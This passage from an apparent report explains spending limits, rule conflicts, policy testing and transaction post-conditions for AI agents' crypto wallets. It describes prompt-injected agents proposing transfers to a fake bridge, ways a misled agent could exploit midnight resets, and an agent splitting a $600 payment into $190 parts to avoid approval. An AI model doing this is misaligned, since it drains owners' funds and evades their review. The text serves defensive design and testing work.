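Engines therefore combine several types. Cobo, which sells a wallet for agents, documents an engine with three stages. The first stage checks whether the owner allows the agent to perform this type of operation, so an agent with permission only for contract calls can't make a plain transfer. The second applies rules about the blockchain, token, destination and value. The third compares running totals with their limits. A refusal at any stage ends the evaluation. If a rule requires approval, Cobo holds the operation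 and notifies the owner, and the agent can check back for the answer.

Owners of Cobo wallets can set both a spending cap and a lower review threshold. With a threshold of $200 and a cap of $1,000, a $150 payment goes through, a $600 payment waits for the owner, and the engine refuses a $1,500 payment. When a payment exceeds a limit, the refusal includes the running total, the limit and when there will be room for more spending. These details help an agent decide whether to wait or reduce the amount, but they also show a misled agent exactly how much it can still spend.

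An engine also needs a rule for missing information. Cobo converts tokens to dollars at market prices, and if it has no price for a token, it skips the dollar limit and lets the operation proceed. An agent could then send any amount of that token unless the owner had also set a limit in the token's own units. Wang's AESP, the agent payment protocol described earlier, doesn't convert assets to dollars. Each asset has its own limit, and a payment in an asset without one goes to the owner for review. This is safer, but there is no combined cap. Daily limits of 1,000 USDC and 0.4 ETH would allow a total of $2,000 a day at the example's prices.

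Rules can also run inside a smart-contract wallet, where the network enforces them. *ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) defines the fields of such a policy for agents: permitted actions, permitted and blocked contracts, a cap per transaction, start and end times, and an optional daily cap. Both caps are in wei, a unit of ETH. A USDC transfer sends no ETH, so a wallet that applied the caps literally wouldn't limit USDC payments. The interface also has no way to refer an action to a person, because the contract either executes the action or cancels it.

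### What MetaMask's modes check

MetaMask offers Beast Mode to experienced users who want fewer interruptions than in Guard Mode. The two sets of rules compare as follows.

| | Guard Mode | Beast Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scan | Yes | Yes |
| Lists of permitted networks, addresses and token recipients | Yes | No |
| Limit on value leaving in 24 hours | Yes | No |
| Owner's approval needed for | Malicious or risky transactions, anything outside the lists, payments over the limit, a higher limit | Malicious or risky transactions |

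The separate list of token recipients is useful because a USDC transfer is a call to the USDC contract, and the recipient's address appears only in the calldata. A wallet that checked only the contract's address would let the agent send USDC to anyone.

To apply the 24-hour limit, MetaMask simulates each transaction, estimates the dollar value of the tokens that leave, and adds it to the total after the transaction is sent. It counts the full value of every swap, so if an agent swaps 10 USDC for ETH and then the ETH for DAI, the total rises by $20, although the owner still holds about $10. An agent that makes ten $1,000 swaps a day would need a limit of $10,000, which would also let a misled agent send away $10,000 of the example wallet's $11,395.

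The total can also be too low. It leaves out signed messages and may miss transactions that MetaMask can't simulate or that don't go through its servers. MetaMask advises owners to rely on their allowlists when it can't track a payment. The total doesn't include later withdrawals by a spender with an allowance, such as the 7,400 USDC that the exchange contract could take after the example swap.

Exceeding MetaMask's limit triggers an approval request rather than a refusal, so the limit caps the loss only if the owner rejects the bad requests.

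### Limits that reset and limits that roll

Suppose an agent may spend $1,000 a day and its spending total resets at midnight. A misled agent can send $1,000 at 23:58 and another $1,000 at 00:01. Each payment is within that day's limit, but $2,000 leaves the account in three minutes.

A rolling limit looks back from the moment of each payment:

payments in the previous 24 hours + new payment ≤ limit

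At 00:01 the left side would be $2,000, so the engine refuses the second payment. No other timing gets around the rule. Before the engine allowed the last payment in any 24-hour period, it counted that payment and all the earlier ones in the period, so their total can't exceed the limit.

Both fixed and rolling windows are in use. Stripe, a payments company, starts the period for every date-based spending limit on its cards at midnight UTC, which is early evening in New York. With the default limit of $500 a day, a cardholder's agent could spend $1,000 within minutes, half just before midnight UTC and half just after. Spending permissions on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, have the same weakness because the amount used resets after a fixed period. Cobo, MetaMask and the small open-source project Kova Wallet use rolling windows. A fixed window is simpler to run because the software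 stores a single total instead of the record of every recent payment that a rolling window needs.

AESP uses rolling windows for its daily and weekly limits but calendar months for its monthly limit. An agent could therefore spend two months' budget around the end of a month, though only as fast as the daily and weekly limits allow.

A rolling limit caps total spending but not how fast the money is spent. Wang warns that an attacker can queue payments for the moment a permitted time window opens and spend the whole daily budget within seconds. Adding a limit over a shorter period slows this down. Cobo offers limits over one hour, 24 hours, seven days and 30 days, and a payment must fit within every limit the owner has set. With limits of $200 an hour and $1,000 a day, an attacker would need at least four hours to spend the daily budget, which gives the owner some time to notice.

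A running total can also fail when requests arrive at the same time. If the engine checks two $600 payments before it records either, both appear to fit under the $1,000 limit, and $1,200 leaves the account. Wang's engine checks the total and reserves the amount before it handles any other request. It releases the reservation only if signing fails, because an agent with a signed transaction could still submit it later. MetaMask adds a payment to its total only after submission, so it needs some other protection against requests that arrive together.

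### When two rules disagree

Suppose an owner writes two rules. One permits payments of up to $1,000 to a travel agency, and the other sets a limit of $200 per payment. The agent then asks to pay the agency $600. The decision depends on how the engine combines the rules.

| How the engine combines rules | Decision on the $600 payment |
|---|---|
| Any matching rule may permit it | Allow |
| Any matching rule may forbid it | Refuse |
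| A specific rule replaces a general one | Allow |
| The first matching rule decides | Depends on the order |

AESP uses the first method. A request goes through if it passes all eight checks of any one policy, so the travel rule permits the $600 and the other rule has no effect. Wang intends each policy to grant a separate permission, such as one for each supplier. However, daily limits aren't added together, because AESP keeps one running total per agent and asset. Two policies with daily limits of 1,000 and 500 USDC therefore allow 1,000 a day, not 1,500. If no policy permits a request, AESP asks the owner.

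AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses the second method in AgentCore, a service for running AI agents. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, the engine refuses any request that no rule permits, and one matching prohibition overrides any number of permissions. If the owner wrote the $200 limit as a prohibition, it would stop the travel payment. Turnkey, a wallet provider, also gives prohibitions priority, but a required number of the organisation's most senior users can override them.

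If a limit must hold no matter what rules someone adds later, it is better to let any single rule block a payment. The owner then has to write each exception into the prohibition, as in "no payment above $200, except to the travel agency". Letting any single rule approve a payment makes exceptions easy to add, but one careless rule can override the others.

Ripple, which provides wallets to companies, uses the third method. In its example, a wallet has a general limit of 10 ETH per transaction and a 50 ETH limit for transactions made with one program's login credentials. That program can send 30 ETH because its own limit replaces the general one, which would block anyone else from sending that amount. A matching specific rule also switches off the wallet's general running totals. If the wallet had a general limit of 100 ETH a day and the program had no daily limit of its own, the program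 could send 50 ETH any number of times a day. Ripple also exempts "sweeps", which collect funds from wallets, from every spending policy.

Under the fourth method, the owner has to put the rules in the right order. In an example from Fireblocks' *How Policies work*, one rule requires one approval for transfers above $1 million, and another requires two for transfers above $10 million. If the $1 million rule comes first, a $20 million transfer matches it and needs only one approval. Fireblocks tells customers to put stricter rules first, and limits over a period before limits on single transactions.

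### Testing one invented request

An owner can catch many such mistakes by giving the engine an invented request and looking at the decision. Silence Laboratories' *Dry Run a Policy* describes this kind of policy simulation for a wallet service. The owner submits one transaction with either a draft policy or the policy already in force. The engine that handles real signing requests then evaluates the transaction against that policy without signing or saving anything.

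The tool can repeat the request up to 100 times by default, so users can test running totals. In the documentation's example, a policy allows an agent to sign the same message at most twice in 24 hours. Three attempts return "allow", "allow" and "deny", and the count stays at two after the refusal. The tool can't yet simulate approvals by several people or checks by outside services.

Cloud companies have similar tools for deciding who may use which files and servers. AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* describes one that also identifies the rule behind most decisions. The user must supply many of the facts the rules depend on, such as the date or network address, and AWS warns that results can differ from the live system's. PolicyLayer, which sells spending controls for agents, has a public web page called *Policy Simulator* where visitors can test one invented payment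 against hourly, daily and per-transaction limits.

The invented request can also be a copy of a real one. Fireblocks' *Policy inspector* describes a tool that re-evaluates a past transfer and shows which rules the transfer matched and why. Fireblocks recommends the tool for testing a policy change before going live, but it always uses the current policy, so the change would already have to be active. It also covers only transfers, so it can't show how the rules treat an unlimited allowance.

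Requests near the edge of a rule make good tests. Kova Wallet refuses a payment that would bring the total exactly to the limit, while AESP allows it. Other useful tests are payments on both sides of midnight, a token without a price, and two new payees in a row. The last test matters for AESP because its "first payment" check applies to the agent's first payment under a policy, not to the first payment to each payee. Once the owner has approved that payment, one to a second new payee can pass without review.

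### Replaying past payments

Testing a rule with invented requests depends on someone thinking of the right ones. Replaying real past requests includes those the owner has forgotten or never knew about.

Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a tool that tests changes to cloud permissions by replaying past access attempts. The tool retrieves up to 90 days of attempts, evaluates them under both the current and proposed rules, and lists every attempt whose result differs. It re-evaluates attempts under the current rules instead of using their original results because other rules may have changed since then. If it lacks the information to evaluate an attempt, it reports the result as unknown. It doesn't support rules with conditions, and a simulation fails if there are more than 5,000 attempts to replay.

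Payment companies use replay to test fraud rules. When a business proposes a rule, Stripe finds the past payments that match it and groups them by outcome: disputed, refunded, blocked or failed, and successful. For a rule that blocks payments, the business can see how much known fraud and how many good payments the rule would have stopped. A rule that allows more payments is harder to judge because, as Stripe points out, nobody can know which of the blocked payments would have been fraudulent. An owner who wants to relax an agent's rules has the same problem with the payments the old rules refused.

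Lithic's *Backtesting Authorization Rules* describes testing a draft rule for payment cards by replaying past payments. In its sample report, the current rule approves 800 payments and declines 50, while the draft approves 750 and declines 100. A person needs to read the report's examples of individual payments, because the counts don't show whether the 50 extra declines were mistakes. The replay evaluates each rule on its own, so it can't reveal conflicts between rules. Checkout.com's *Upgrade to Pro* describes a replay that compares a whole test strategy with the live one.

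Lithic generally can't replay rules based on running totals, which are difficult to replay accurately. Suppose an agent made payments of $700, $400 and $300 on one day, and the owner wants to test a $1,000 daily limit. The new rule would allow the $700 payment, refuse the $400 one, and allow the $300 one, which brings the total to exactly $1,000. Software that used the historical total would also count the $400 and wrongly refuse the third payment. An accurate replay has to process the payments in order and count only the payments the new rule would allow.

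### Running new rules silently beside the old ones

New rules can also run on live requests while the old rules continue to make the decisions. AgentCore offers this for each rule separately. AWS checks a rule in "LOG_ONLY" mode against every request and records when it matched and when it would have changed the decision. If the rule would never have changed a decision, enforcing it wouldn't block the agent's current requests.

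The silent rules can use the same live information as the enforced ones, so this method avoids some gaps in old records. But AgentCore tests each silent rule only against the enforced rules, not against other silent ones. Suppose the owner tests a new permission for travel payments at the same time as a new prohibition on payments above $500. The log would show a $600 travel payment as newly allowed, although the two rules together would block it.

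AgentCore also has a setting with the same name for the whole engine. If an owner selects that one by mistake, the service enforces none of the rules, including the old ones, and only records what they would have done.

This kind of test takes time. Checkout.com's *Build and test risk strategies* (2026) says that patterns can take between 24 hours and three months to become clear, and that a month with unusually high sales may not represent later traffic. An agent that makes 200 payments a month may need closer to three months.

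### Searching every possible request

Replays and silent tests cover only requests that someone has made. A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula, can cover every request the rules can describe. The owner states a property, such as "no payment above $1,000 goes through without approval". Software translates the rules into a formula and adds the opposite of the property. The solver looks for a request that satisfies both. It either finds one, which is an exact example of the fault, or proves that none exists.

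AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes free tools that do this for Cedar, a language for access rules. AWS used the proof checker Lean to prove that the translation into formulas is correct. In AWS's example, a photo-sharing service lets people view their own photos and any public photo. A developer splits this rule into three simpler ones, including a prohibition on viewing private photos. The tool reports that the new rules permit less than the original, although they look equivalent. The prohibition overrides the owners' permission, so people can no longer see their own private photos.

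A solver checks only the property it is given. "Every payment above $200 needs approval" can be true of a policy that lets an agent send fifty payments of $190 without approval, or $9,500 in total. To limit the loss, the property has to cover the running total too. The formula must also include what the engine does when information is missing. Otherwise, a proof that Cobo's dollar limit holds would not cover tokens without a price.

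### Comparing two rule sets

The same search can compare an old policy with a new one. The most important difference is the set of actions that the new rules allow and the old rules did not:

newly allowed = allowed by the new rules − allowed by the old rules

Here "allowed" means the action goes through without a person's approval, and the minus sign removes everything the old rules already allowed. If any action remains, the change loosens the rules. Reversing the two sides gives the actions that the new rules no longer allow. An edit that changes a refusal into a request for approval adds nothing to the first set, but it lets a tired owner approve something the old rules refused, so a screen should show such edits too.

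Suppose the old rule requires the owner's approval for every payment above $50. The new one requires it for payments above $200 and for the first payment to any new payee. Under the new rule, payments above $50 and up to $200 to payees the agent has used before no longer need approval, but payments of up to $50 to new payees now do. Cedar Analysis would label these rule sets "incomparable", because each allows something the other doesn't. Its other labels are "equivalent", "more permissive" and "less permissive".

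AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes a check built into the editor for cloud permissions. When someone edits a policy, the check determines whether the new version grants any access that the old one didn't and highlights the statement responsible. A similar check in an agent's wallet could warn an owner that deleting the last address from an AESP allowlist lets the agent pay anyone.

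### A replay of 200 payments

Comparing rule sets shows which actions a change affects, but not how often those actions occur. The owner can find that out by replaying the agent's history, which in this invented example includes 200 payments from last month.

| Amount | Payments |
|---|---|
| Under $50 | 180 |
| $50 to $200 | 15 |
| Above $200 | 5 |

None was for exactly $50. Twelve were first payments to new payees, and two of those twelve were above $200.

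The old rule requires approval for every payment above $50, which gives 15 + 5 = 20 requests. The new rule requires approval for the five payments above $200 and the 12 to new payees. Two payments are in both groups, so the total is 5 + 12 − 2 = 15 requests.

The new rule cuts the owner's approval requests by a quarter, but it changes far more than five decisions. Suppose that of the ten new payees who received $200 or less, seven received under $50 and three received more. The new rule then drops 12 of the old requests, all for medium-sized payments to familiar payees, and adds seven for payments under $50 to new payees. The owner should look at those 19 payments before choosing a rule, because the two totals alone suggest a minor change.

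Replay measures the reviewer's workload, but not how many requests the reviewer can handle carefully or how much money a misled agent could take. Under the old rule, the agent could empty the account in $50 payments without asking anyone, and under the new one it could do so in $200 payments to any payee it had used before. An attacker could become such a payee by first getting the agent to request a harmless-looking $5 payment.

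A rolling cap limits that loss. Suppose the engine refuses any payment that would bring the total for 24 hours above $1,000.

| Rule | Requests in the replay | Most the agent could send in 24 hours without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ask above $50 | 20 | The whole balance |
| Ask above $200 or for a new payee | 15 | The whole balance |
| The second rule with a $1,000 cap | 15 | $1,000 |

The last row assumes that the agent has never spent more than $1,000 in any 24 hours. If the most it had spent in 24 hours was $640, the replay would show that the cap wouldn't have blocked any of its payments. This helps in choosing a cap the agent can work under. The rule itself limits losses, even from new kinds of attack, as long as the engine counts every way money can leave, including allowances.

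### How agents and attackers depart from the record

A replay assumes that the agent would have made the same requests under different rules. Suppose one of the five large payments was $600 for a flight. The replay predicts one request for approval, but an agent that has learned about the $200 threshold might pay in three parts of $190 and one of $30, if the seller accepts that, and the owner would get no request. An agent might do this even when it isn't under attack, because splitting the payment may look like a sensible way to finish the task. A silent test wouldn't reveal this behaviour either, because the agent never encounters the new rule.

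A refusal can also change the agent's later actions. If the engine refuses the flight, the agent may not book the hotel, or it may book a train and a different hotel. The later payments in the history then belong to a trip that wouldn't have taken place.

Rules are harder to test against attacks because a payment history may not contain any. If an owner finds no attacks among 200 past payments, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That estimate assumes that future payments will resemble past ones, and an attacker can deliberately make them different. Checkout.com recommends regular testing partly because fraudsters keep developing new techniques.

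Replaying past transactions can mislead an owner if they include no attack like the three-dollar licence key scam that Zscaler found. A rule that requires approval only for payments above $50 would let that purchase through, while a rule that requires approval for new payees would catch it. But the replay would show only that adding the new-payee condition to a $200 threshold raises the number of approval requests from five a month to 15. An owner who relied on the replay would drop the new-payee condition.

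Invented attacks can fill part of this gap, and a solver can find permitted actions that nobody has thought of. The owner can learn how the agent responds to a refusal only by letting it work under rules that the engine enforces, preferably with test money. Test money isn't always an option. Circle, for example, applies its spending policies only to wallets that hold real funds, so a trial there has to use a small real balance.

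## Keeping the executed transaction within what was approved

The owner who approves the example swap expects 0.398 ETH because the wallet's simulation produced that result. The network executes the swap later, at whatever price the exchange then offers. State drift between the check and the execution can make an accurate preview wrong even if nobody alters the signed transaction.

Ordinary trading causes some drift because every trade on the exchange moves its price. Attackers can also cause drift on purpose, as in Ghosh's tests of Proof-Gated Signing, a system for guarding agents' wallets. Human review leaves more time for drift, because an approval request may wait for hours while an automatic check takes a fraction of a second.

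Simulating again just before signing catches changes that happened during the wait, but an attacker can still make changes after the signature. Catching those requires a test that runs as part of the transaction, such as a *post-condition*, which runs at the end and cancels the transaction's effects if the outcome falls outside stated bounds.

### The minimum return on a swap

The example swap already has such a limit, the minimum return of 0.394 ETH in its calldata. If the exchange would pay less, its code cancels the swap.

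An invented exchange shows what this prevents. Like those in Ghosh's tests, it holds reserves of two tokens and sets its price by a formula:

ETH paid out = ETH reserve × USDC paid in ÷ (USDC reserve + USDC paid in)

Suppose the reserves are 221,000 USDC and 88.4 ETH, and the exchange first deducts a 0.05 percent fee from each payment. The owner's 1,000 USDC then buys 0.398 ETH. In a *sandwich attack*, a trader sees the pending swap and buys ETH before it executes, which raises the price. The owner then buys at the higher price, and the trader sells right afterward.

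If the swap had no minimum, an attacker who bought ETH with 100,000 USDC would leave the owner with 0.189 ETH, worth $472. The attacker would make about $457 before network fees. With the minimum at 0.394 ETH, the attacker can spend only about 1,100 USDC before the owner's swap fails, which reduces the profit to about $9.

The minimum protects only the ETH coming in. If a misled agent adds a small transfer of another token to the same request, the swap still meets its minimum. The agent also chooses the minimum, and in Ghosh's sandwich scenarios, the misled agent had set it to zero.

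A minimum return also works only if the exchange's code enforces it. If an administrator replaces that code after the owner signs, the new code could ignore the minimum and use the unlimited allowance to take all 8,400 USDC. An ordinary payment, where the owner cares how much the payee receives, has no equivalent to a minimum return, and neither does a change of ownership.

### From a simulation to enforced limits

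Proof-Gated Signing extends the idea to the whole wallet. It requires a smart-contract wallet and a *guard*, a program that sits between the agent and the signing key. The guard, not the agent, sets the limits.

1. **Simulate.** The guard runs the proposed actions on a copy of the current state.
2. **Extract the effects.** It records the change in every asset with a known price, the remaining allowances, the owners of any contracts the wallet owns, and the amounts that approved payees received.
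3. **Check the policy.** The guard refuses the request if the simulation fails or the effects break a fixed rule, such as the rule that an untrusted spender may not keep an allowance. A solver then searches for prices within 0.5 percent of the market price at which the owner's loss would be too large.
4. **Derive post-conditions.** The wallet may pay out no more than it did in the simulation, and it must receive at least 99 percent of what it received there. The solver checks that every outcome within these bounds satisfies the loss rule. If one doesn't, the guard removes the one percent tolerance and tries again, and if that also fails, it refuses the request.
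5. **Execute and test.** The guard signs a single call that contains the actions and the post-conditions. The wallet notes its balances, runs the actions, tests the post-conditions, and cancels everything if any test fails.

The fifth step is a single transaction, so nobody can change the state between the actions and the test. If the transaction goes through, its outcome is within the bounds, even if the blockchain's state changed after the simulation.

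The loss rule allows for ordinary trading costs:

loss = value paid out − value received − payments to approved payees

loss ≤ 3% × (value paid out − payments to approved payees) + $25

Losses also count towards a budget of $5,000 per session. These are the settings from Ghosh's tests, and an owner could choose others.

### The limits on the example swap

The example request contains no payments to approved payees. At market prices, the wallet pays out $1,000 and receives $995, so the loss is $5 and the limit is 3% × $1,000 + $25 = $55.

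The solver must also check the least favourable prices, with USDC at $1.005 and ETH at $2,487.50. At those prices, the wallet pays out $1,005, and the limit rises to 3% × 1,005 + 25 = $55.15. With the one percent tolerance, at least 0.99 × 0.398 = 0.39402 ETH must arrive.

| Case | ETH received | Loss | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market prices, as simulated | 0.398 | $5.00 | $55.00 |
| Worst prices, as simulated | 0.398 | $14.98 | $55.15 |
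| Worst prices, lowest permitted return | 0.39402 | $24.88 | $55.15 |

The loss stays below the limit in every case, so the guard signs. The loss rule alone would allow as little as 0.3819 ETH, so the one percent tolerance is the stricter limit here. A person could check this case by hand, because the loss is always greatest at the least favourable prices and the lowest permitted return. Ghosh acknowledges that a policy this simple doesn't need the solver, but uses it because it can handle more complicated policies and report the exact prices that cause a refusal.

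The new ETH limit is almost the same as the swap's existing minimum of 0.394. The added protection comes from the other limits, which allow the wallet's USDC balance to fall by no more than 1,000 and don't allow the balance of any other priced asset to fall at all. If the exchange's code had been replaced and tried to take 8,400 USDC during the swap, the wallet would cancel the transaction.

The calculation assumes that the exchange contract is on the owner's list of trusted spenders. The guard would then also sign the unlimited allowance, because the ban on leftover allowances applies only to untrusted spenders. The post-condition would only stop the allowance from exceeding its simulated value, which is practically unlimited. The exchange could then take the remaining 7,400 USDC in a later transaction that doesn't pass through the guard.

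If the exchange weren't on the list of trusted spenders, the guard would reject the unlimited allowance but accept one for exactly 1,000 USDC, since the swap would use it up. An owner who wants protection from unnecessary allowances should therefore keep the list very short or review allowances separately.

### Results on 260 scenarios

Ghosh tested the system on a private test blockchain with a wallet holding about $1.85 million. Ghosh used 140 harmful scenarios (ten variants of each of 14 kinds of attack) and 120 harmless ones. A scenario counted as harmful if, without any defence, more than a dollar reached an attacker or was destroyed, or a contract the wallet owned changed owner. This definition doesn't depend on the policy, so the defence couldn't score well simply by agreeing with its own rules.

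| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios passed | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| List of permitted contracts and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy, without post-conditions | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Post-conditions, but no check on what payees receive | 86.4% | 97.5% | $80,000 |
| Full Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

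Fifty of the harmful scenarios involved state drift. Simulation with the policy but no post-conditions missed all 50, even though each simulation was accurate when it ran. The allowlist missed 40 because those attacks used permitted contracts. It stopped the other 10, in which an exchange's code changed, only because that exchange wasn't on the list.

With the full system, attackers gained nothing in any of the 50 cases. In 40 of them, the wallet cancelled the transaction. In the other 10, the attacker could read the post-conditions in the pending transaction and push the price as far as those conditions allowed, but found no profitable way to do it.

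That last result depends on the exchange. Ghosh's exchanges charged 0.3 percent on each trade, and a sandwich attacker pays the fee twice. In the invented exchange with a 0.05 percent fee, the attacker could still make about nine dollars from the example swap with a one percent tolerance. Ghosh estimates that, in general, an informed attacker can take up to roughly the tolerance, which here is one percent of the ETH received.

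The check on what payees receive guarded against changes to a token's transfer fee. In ten attacks, the token's owner set the fee to zero while the transaction was being checked, then raised it to between 30 and 90 percent. The wallet sent the intended amount, so its balance looked right, but the payee received only 10 to 70 percent of it. An audit of the first draft had found that the system credited the amount sent instead of the amount received. Without the corrected check, all ten attacks succeeded.

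The test results are better evidence of which mechanism stops which kind of attack than of how many real attacks the system would stop. Ghosh designed both the scenarios and the defence, used simplified exchanges, and didn't replay real thefts. Ghosh added three kinds of attack to probe the system's limits, and one of them exposed the consequences of the payment flaw. A repeat of all 1,300 runs gave identical results, which confirms that the software behaves consistently but is not an independent replication. This work does not measure how often real transactions drift between simulation and execution, so the size of the problem in everyday use remains unknown.

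### An AI reviewer with and without the simulation

Some developers propose using a second AI model as the reviewer. Ghosh gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the user's task and the decoded actions for 60 of the harmful and 60 of the harmless scenarios, once without the simulated effects and once with them. The model prevented 58.3 percent of the attacks both times, while Proof-Gated Signing prevented 93.3 percent on the same scenarios.

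The unchanged total hides large differences between kinds of request. The table gives the number of correct outcomes out of five.

| Kind of request | Without the simulation | With the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fake exchange | 1 | 5 |
| Exchange whose code changes after the check | 3 | 0 |
| Swap without a minimum, before a price attack | 5 | 4 |
| Token whose fee rises after the check | 0 | 0 |
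| Fake bridge | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless swap without a minimum | 0 | 4 |
| Harmless swap at a high cost | 1 | 5 |

The simulation exposed the fake exchange by showing how little money would come back. But when an exchange's code was going to change after the check, the simulation showed an ordinary trade, and the model went from approving two of the five requests to all five. Ghosh considers this the most important finding for overseeing agents. Five cases are too few to measure the size of the effect, but a plausible explanation is that the simulation accurately showed a state that would no longer exist when the transaction ran.

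The AI reviewer noticed one danger that simulation cannot show. Without the simulation, it rejected every large swap that had no minimum return, although no attack had begun. It also rejected the harmless swaps that had no minimum, but this matters little if the agent can add one and ask again.

Ghosh also had two Claude models operate the wallet while reading hostile instructions. Both ignored a false invoice and a fake exchange, but both proposed sending money to a fake bridge. Proof-Gated Signing blocked the transfers because money would leave the wallet with nothing coming back. It would block transfers to a real bridge for the same reason, so an owner who uses bridges has to list the genuine ones. The protection then depends on that list being correct.

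### Losses within the rules

All nine attacks that succeeded against the full system drained funds slowly. A dishonest exchange took about 1.8 percent of each swap, which the loss rule allows as an ordinary trading cost, and the agent kept trading there. The session budget eventually stopped the trades, limiting the attacker's gain to between $4,530 and $4,760 in each case, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without a defence.

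The example wallet holds $11,395 after the swap, so with a $5,000 budget per session, the owner could lose 44 percent of their money in one session. The owner would need a much lower budget. A rolling 24-hour budget would also be safer than a per-session one, because an attacker who can start a new session gets a new budget.

A lower budget stops honest trading sooner, since fees and price changes also use it up. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each, 200 in total. Of these, 183 went through, and the budget blocked nine. In the three sessions where the budget blocked transactions, the first refusal came after 23 to 31 transactions. When prices on the test exchanges drifted from the fixed prices that the guard used, only 155 went through. The guard therefore needs current prices, although this drop came from the test's fixed price source.

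In the main test, the full system refused three harmless requests, all swaps of about $100,000 to $117,000. They cost between 2.2 and 2.6 percent, below the three percent limit, but would have exceeded it at the least favourable prices in the permitted range. The owner could raise the limit to allow such trades, but that would also let a dishonest exchange take more from each one.

The extra checks add a median of 41,100 units of gas, the measure of computation that Ethereum charges for, to a median transaction of 89,900. With ETH at $2,500, that costs about ten cents when gas is cheap (1 gwei, or a billionth of an ETH, per unit) and about three dollars at 30 gwei, which is noticeable on a $1,000 swap that already costs five dollars. The guard's decision took a median of 163 milliseconds, most of it spent on the simulation.

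The system can't catch some losses. It can't check how a signed permit message is used later, it doesn't track NFTs, and it relies on the tokens it does track to report accurate balances. The agent can also bypass the limits if it holds the signing key and can call the wallet's unguarded function directly.

### Letting a transaction inspect its own changes

A wallet's own code can test only what its programmers thought to include. On the discussion page for *EIP-7906*, a proposed change to Ethereum, a developer who works with Safe wallets explains that their safety checks cover a chosen list of assets, approvals and settings, while attacks tend to use something not on the list. Checking that no allowance has changed would mean comparing the allowances for every token and every possible spender.

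*EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025) would solve this by letting a transaction read a list of everything it has changed. The network already keeps most of this information while it executes a transaction, but contracts can't access it. Two new instructions would let them read changes to ETH balances, stored data, contract code and account nonces (running counters), as well as the events that contracts logged.

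The design builds on *frame transactions*, a planned format that divides a transaction into parts called frames. The first frames validate the transaction and arrange payment of the network fee, and the next ones carry out the actions. One or more assertion frames come last, and they can read the changes but not alter anything. If an assertion fails, the network undoes all the actions but keeps the fee, because refunding it would let attackers make the network do large amounts of work without paying.

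In the example, an assertion could require at least 0.394 ETH to arrive, no more than 1,000 USDC to leave, and the exchange's allowance to be zero afterwards. The agent's original request would fail the last requirement, and the corrected one would pass. The network deducts its fee from the payer's ETH balance before the actions run, so the software has to allow for it. Otherwise a fair swap could appear to return too little ETH.

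An assertion can also protect information that involves no tokens. The Bybit thieves first changed the stored address of the program that controlled the exchange's wallet. An assertion that this address must stay the same would have undone the change, but the thieves had substituted the whole request and would have left the assertion out. Forshtat and colleagues therefore advise smart-contract wallets to reject any transaction that lacks the required assertion. The contract that checks the assertion must also be impossible to upgrade, or a malicious transaction could replace it before the check runs.

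### Strict limits and failed transactions

The strictest assertion lists the permitted changes and forbids all others. This works well for a simple token transfer, where one balance falls, another rises by the same amount, and nothing else may happen. A swap is harder because some services choose the route at execution. The same trade might then pass through different exchanges and change different stored data, so a strict list prepared at signing would cancel a good trade.

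Participants on the discussion page disagreed about how common such trades are. Forshtat guessed that they make up a small share of transactions, but had no data. Another developer thought they were more frequent and proposed testing the result the user cares about, such as "I give A, I receive B", within tolerances the user sets. That developer wanted to rely on events because they describe transfers and approvals in a standard form. Forshtat replied that a contract can change important data without emitting an event, as in an attack that secretly adds new signers to a shared wallet.

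It makes sense to be strict about permissions and ownership, which an ordinary swap has no reason to change beyond the allowance it needs, and to allow a tolerance on amounts. The tolerance still involves a choice. If the price of ETH rises by two percent while the approval request waits, a fair swap would return only about 0.390 ETH. That is still worth $995, but it is below the approved minimum of 0.394 ETH, so the swap fails and the owner still pays a network fee.

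A tolerance of five percent would let that trade through, but it would also let an attacker take up to about $50. A tolerance of 0.1 percent would limit the attacker to about a dollar, but ordinary price movements would often stop the trade. If the price has moved too far during a long wait, the wallet should show the owner a new request before it signs. It shouldn't quietly lower the minimum to match a new simulation, because the owner never approved the lower figure.

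An assertion can also give false confidence if it compares the outcome with the wrong information. The actions run before the assertion, so an attacker can use them to move the price that it looks up. Forshtat and colleagues recommend fixing minimum amounts and permitted spenders at signing, or using values from before the transaction. An attacker might also write thousands of useless events so that an assertion runs out of gas before it reaches the important one. The wallet must therefore treat an unfinished assertion as failed.

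Even a complete assertion applies only to the transaction that contains it, so it can't stop a spender from using an existing allowance later. Similarly, a bridge deposit may pass every test on the first blockchain and still go wrong on the second.

Cancelling the actions but keeping the fee creates a problem for companies that pay fees on users' behalf. A user may repay the company in tokens as one of the transaction's actions. If the user's own assertion then fails, the network undoes the repayment, but the company has still paid the fee. One participant explained on the *EIP-7906* page that a user could drain a company's ETH this way at no cost. The proposal's developers suggest collecting the tokens during validation, before the company agrees to pay. The objection is that Ethereum's public pool of pending transactions would reject such a transaction, so it would have to travel through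 a separate network.

### The proposal's status in December 2026

EIP-7906 is still a draft, and Ethereum wallets can't use it yet. Ethereum's developers are considering it for Hegotá, a network upgrade planned for 2027. In September, the Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) put it in the second-highest group, which the foundation expected to ship unless delays forced a cut. The proposal was already running on a public test network. Seven contributors gave it an average grade of 2.43 out of 4, closer to "on the bubble" than to "high priority", but the foundation ranked it higher after discussion. The foundation also suggested limiting assertions to reading events and stored data that the transaction had touched. Geth's developers called the proposal one of the most critical security improvements to Ethereum.

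That support hasn't secured EIP-7906 a place in the upgrade. *EIP-8081* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025), the upgrade's official list, had it as "Considered for Inclusion" in mid-November. According to Ethereum's *Hegotá* page, this status means that development teams are evaluating a proposal, not that it will ship.

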